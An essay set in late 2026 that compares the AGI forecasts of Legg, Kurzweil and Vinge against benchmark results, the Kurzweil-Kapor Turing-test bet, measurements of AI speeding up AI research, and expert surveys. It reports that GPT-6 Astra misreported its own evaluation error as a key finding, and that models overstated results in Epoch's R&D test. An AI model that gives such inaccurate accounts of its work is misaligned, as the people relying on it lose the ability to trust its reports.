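None of the three dates has passed. As of early December 2026, Legg's date of 2028 is just over a year away, Kurzweil's forecast runs until the end of 2029, and Vinge's range ends in 2030. AI systems can now do some things that no person has ever managed, but they fail at some tasks that office workers do every week, so how close each forecast is to coming true depends on what each man required of AI.

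### Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor

Only Kurzweil's forecast has written rules for deciding whether it came true. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to *Bet 1*, the wager's page on the Long Bets website, the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

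*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the procedure. Three judges interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The judges must not know the three people, even by reputation, and every candidate may invent a life story. The rules also exclude people who use machine intelligence to enhance their own, so a judge presumably can't run the transcripts through an AI detector.

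The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking makes the bet harder to win than it looks. If the computer imitates a person so well that the judges can only guess, each judge ranks the candidates at random and calls the lowest one the machine. The computer then passes 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time. A real person in its place would do no better, because passing requires a place in the top half. The chance is above 50% only because of ties.

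Each session includes at least three such trials, but the rules don't say how many the computer must pass. The perfect imitation has a 92% chance of success if it needs to pass only one of three trials, 59% if it needs two, and 18% if it needs all three. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member has to settle the details.

The best-known recent experiment was much easier for the machine. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each judge chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a human character, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Random guessing would have given 50%.

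Kapor and Kurzweil's judges have two hours with each candidate, 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen's. They can teach it a new game, or return to something it said an hour earlier. If a judge has a 5% chance of catching the machine in any five minutes, it will go undetected in 95% of five-minute tests but only 29% of two-hour tests (0.95²⁴). Jones and Bergen's result is therefore weak evidence about the bet, although it is good evidence about brief conversation.

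Kurzweil has not tried to win with a short test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that when the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed an easier version, he found it lacking, published his conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he did not think 15 minutes was enough either, although language models had already convinced some people.

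The bet is still open. Kurzweil can call for a session before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money for it. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) is about this bet, and in November 2025 its 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

Kurzweil could lose the bet even if AGI arrives in time. A machine that answers a hard mathematics question in seconds will reveal that it isn't human, so someone has to build or instruct one to hide its abilities, and AI companies earn their money from systems that show them. He could also win with a machine that imitates people superbly but lacks skills the judges never ask about. The bet is a narrower test than the definition of AGI he gave Gary Marcus in 2024, an AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can.

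### Brilliant results and ordinary failures

Nobody has bet on Legg's minimal AGI under agreed rules, but his two-stage test would work as the rules for such a bet. The AI would first attempt a large set of ordinary human tasks, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, people would spend a month or two looking for failures that the tasks missed.

A high average score is not enough to pass a test like that. If there are 1,000 tasks and failures are independent, an AI must fail no more than about one task in 1,400 to have an even chance of passing them all. Legg's standard is lower in another way, because he compares the AI with what people typically do. An AI can still pass if it fails tasks that most people also find impossible.

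The strongest evidence in Legg's favour comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels and calls it effectively human-level on this benchmark.

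Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November, but only with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Whether the higher score should count depends on whether AGI means the model alone or the model plus supporting software. A user wouldn't care about the difference, but Legg's examiners would have to make sure that nobody had tailored the software to their tasks.

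ARC-AGI-3 also tests only part of one weakness that Legg named in December 2025, difficulty learning new skills over a long period. Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game is a kind of learning, but it takes much less time than learning a job.

Some people think AGI has already arrived, or nearly has. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said so when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, which leaves out most actual jobs. He still found areas where the model fell well behind people, but simple errors and invented facts were no longer the problem, so the gaps had become harder to describe. That would also make them harder to find in the second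 stage of Legg's test.

Tests of ordinary work are less encouraging. Epoch AI gave several models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models. None met the staff standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

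A score of 65% does not mean that a model could take over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would have rejected or returned all of these pieces of work, and someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

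The finding that no model met the standard on any task also slightly understates what models can do. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The November round did find that two Claude models could analyse a data centre about as well as a contractor.

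Freelance work shows a similar pattern. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI's work with a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than those Epoch tested, completed 15.8% of the projects to a standard a client would accept, up from 2.5% for the best AI when the benchmark came out. That is a large improvement, but Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six.

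These results count more against Kurzweil's date than against Legg's. Epoch's researchers and professional animators are educated people working in their own fields, and Kurzweil's definition plausibly requires a machine to match them. A typical person could not do most of these jobs either, so an AI could fail at all of them and still meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI. The kind of mistake GPT-6 Astra made is a bigger problem for Legg, because his definition rules out failures that would surprise us in a person. Anyone capable of running that experiment would normally notice that a fifth of the runs had come back empty.

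Minimal AGI therefore looks close but has not arrived. One surprising failure is enough to disqualify a system, and researchers still find such failures in less than a month. Kurzweil seems more likely to win his bet by 2029 than to see his broader forecast come true, because three more years of progress in impersonating people won't necessarily produce a system that can work competently as a lawyer, engineer and physician.

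### Is AI driving its own progress?

Vinge's forecast requires an intelligence that exceeds any person's and takes over the work of making progress. The most striking evidence for the first part comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem as their example of an advance that is hard to date because it needs a new idea. In physics, Fable 5.2 has solved two open theoretical problems, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

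Alpöge also contributed to the proof. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Together they proved a hypothesis that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. This resembles Vinge's third route, in which people work so closely with computers that the users count as superhuman. But nobody thinks that Alpöge has become superhuman in general, and Claude cannot design a clear chart despite its ability in mathematics.

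The best evidence on the second part of Vinge's forecast comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. Its researchers examined performance data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The earlier pace covers March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

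The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and 1.4 with other companies' models included. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how they reached their conclusion.

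The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used METR's figures to estimate how much AI was speeding up its own progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the speed-up at a factor of 1.7. If AI contributes 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, the result is about the same (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

A speed-up of 1.7 is impressive, but it does not require AI to be in charge. Suppose that AI does a share a of the research instantly, and that people do the rest at their old speed. Progress then speeds up by a factor of:

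1/(1 − a)

For a 1.7-fold speedup, a has to be 41%, so people could still be doing more than half of the work, including all the parts that need good judgement. But the formula leaves out computing power. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, so to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold, AI must save them more labour than the formula implies. Lifland and colleagues likewise write that a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

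An experiment by Epoch AI suggests that inventing new training methods is a part of AI R&D that people still do. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

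The two findings are compatible. An AI that writes code, runs experiments and fixes errors can greatly speed up a laboratory without coming up with the laboratory's best ideas. Vinge's superhuman intelligence would come up with those ideas and use them to create its successor. By that standard, the event he predicted has not happened, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Vinge's range has four years left, so his forecast may be more likely to come true than its age suggests.

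### Forecasts of different events

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people may mean when they give a date for advanced AI, including the arrival of a system with certain abilities, its effects on the physical world, the automation of AI research, and the point after which people can no longer change what happens. Two people can agree on when each of these will happen and still publish dates years apart, because their dates refer to different events.

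Lifland and colleagues say a *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is the closest current forecast to Vinge's event, though it covers only one field. Their *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. It would have to be much more capable than Legg's minimal AGI, and more capable than Kurzweil's definition requires.

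All the group's forecasters now expect the first to arrive in 2027, and give the second a 35–65% chance of coming before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In October 2026, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away. The institute he helps direct defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

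Others expect to wait decades. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming that it happens by 2100. The economist John Quiggin (2026), a long-time sceptic, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. He also reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book because he thinks it already covered nearly all of today's claims.

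| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | AGI | Already here |
| Mollick | As good as most experts at most intellectual computer tasks | "Almost" here |
| Legg | AGI | 50% by 2028 until November 2026, then about 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | All the brain's cognitive capabilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
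| Superforecasters | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts in the same survey | Same as above | 2050 |
| Quiggin | Superhuman AI | "20 years away" |

The differences in the upper part of the table are largely about how to define AGI. Brockman and Mollick are describing much the same technology as Legg, who thought a year earlier that it fell short of minimal AGI. Mollick requires an AI to match most experts at most tasks, so it can have serious weaknesses and still qualify. Legg rules out any weakness that would surprise us in a person, so he and Mollick could agree about everything a model did and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

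Definitions explain much less of the gap between the late 2020s and 2050. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, since it has to beat the very best experts, not just the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it a substantial chance of arriving about twenty years before the survey's medians, whereas it should have the later date if definitions were the main source of disagreement.

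Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The dates in the table span 24 years, from 2026 to 2050, so by his estimate differing definitions of AGI account for roughly an eighth to a quarter of the spread. The rest must come from other things, chiefly how fast people expect AI to improve.

How much the definition matters also depends on that expected speed. Someone who thinks automated AI researchers will soon build better ones expects every milestone to arrive within a short time, so the choice of definition hardly changes the date. For someone who expects steady progress, the last few professions could take decades longer to automate than the first, and the date for "every" occupation depends on the slowest one.

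Even the wording of a question can move the answer by decades. In Sandkühler and colleagues' survey, the even-odds date of 2047 was for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they asked other researchers about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about occupations, so its medians may be later than if it had asked about tasks.

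The timing of the surveys also matters, because the institute polled people in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's results and METR's report. Lifland and colleagues published their new dates in November, and they call METR's heavily redacted report the biggest single influence on those dates. In August, even Kokotajlo, the group's most optimistic forecaster, had given a superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's forecast moved that far in three months largely because of one report, so it could move back again.

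### Measuring the present

People who agree on a definition can still disagree about how much AI helps today. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, show why this matters with a simple model of when AI will take over coding. Let u be the factor by which AI currently speeds up a programmer's work, and U the factor at which a company would rather dismiss its programmers than give up AI. If u − 1 doubles every T months, the wait is:

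T × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were u = 2, U = 20 and T = 5 months, which give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. But based on an earlier METR study, he thought u might be as low as 1.04, which would extend the wait to 44 months, until the spring of 2030.

| Current speed-up | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 10 months |
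|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | Spring 2030 | Early 2034 |
| 1.5 | February 2028 | October 2028 | Early 2031 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | November 2028 |

Anthropic employees estimated a speed-up of about four times in April 2026, though people who use a tool every day may overrate it. Every cell in the table uses the same definition and formula, yet the dates range from 2027 to 2034. None is close to 2050, so anyone who expects to wait that long for all the professions must think either that the growth will soon slow sharply or that success in coding is a poor guide to the rest of white-collar work. Epoch's results give some support to the second view, because the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks.

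Some of the earliest forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately delays AGI. Lifland and colleagues' dates assume no substantial slowdown, though they want one because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, their 35–65% estimate falls to about 25–46%. Amodei's proposal to slow the release of advanced models would not by itself have this effect, but an agreement to stop training them would.
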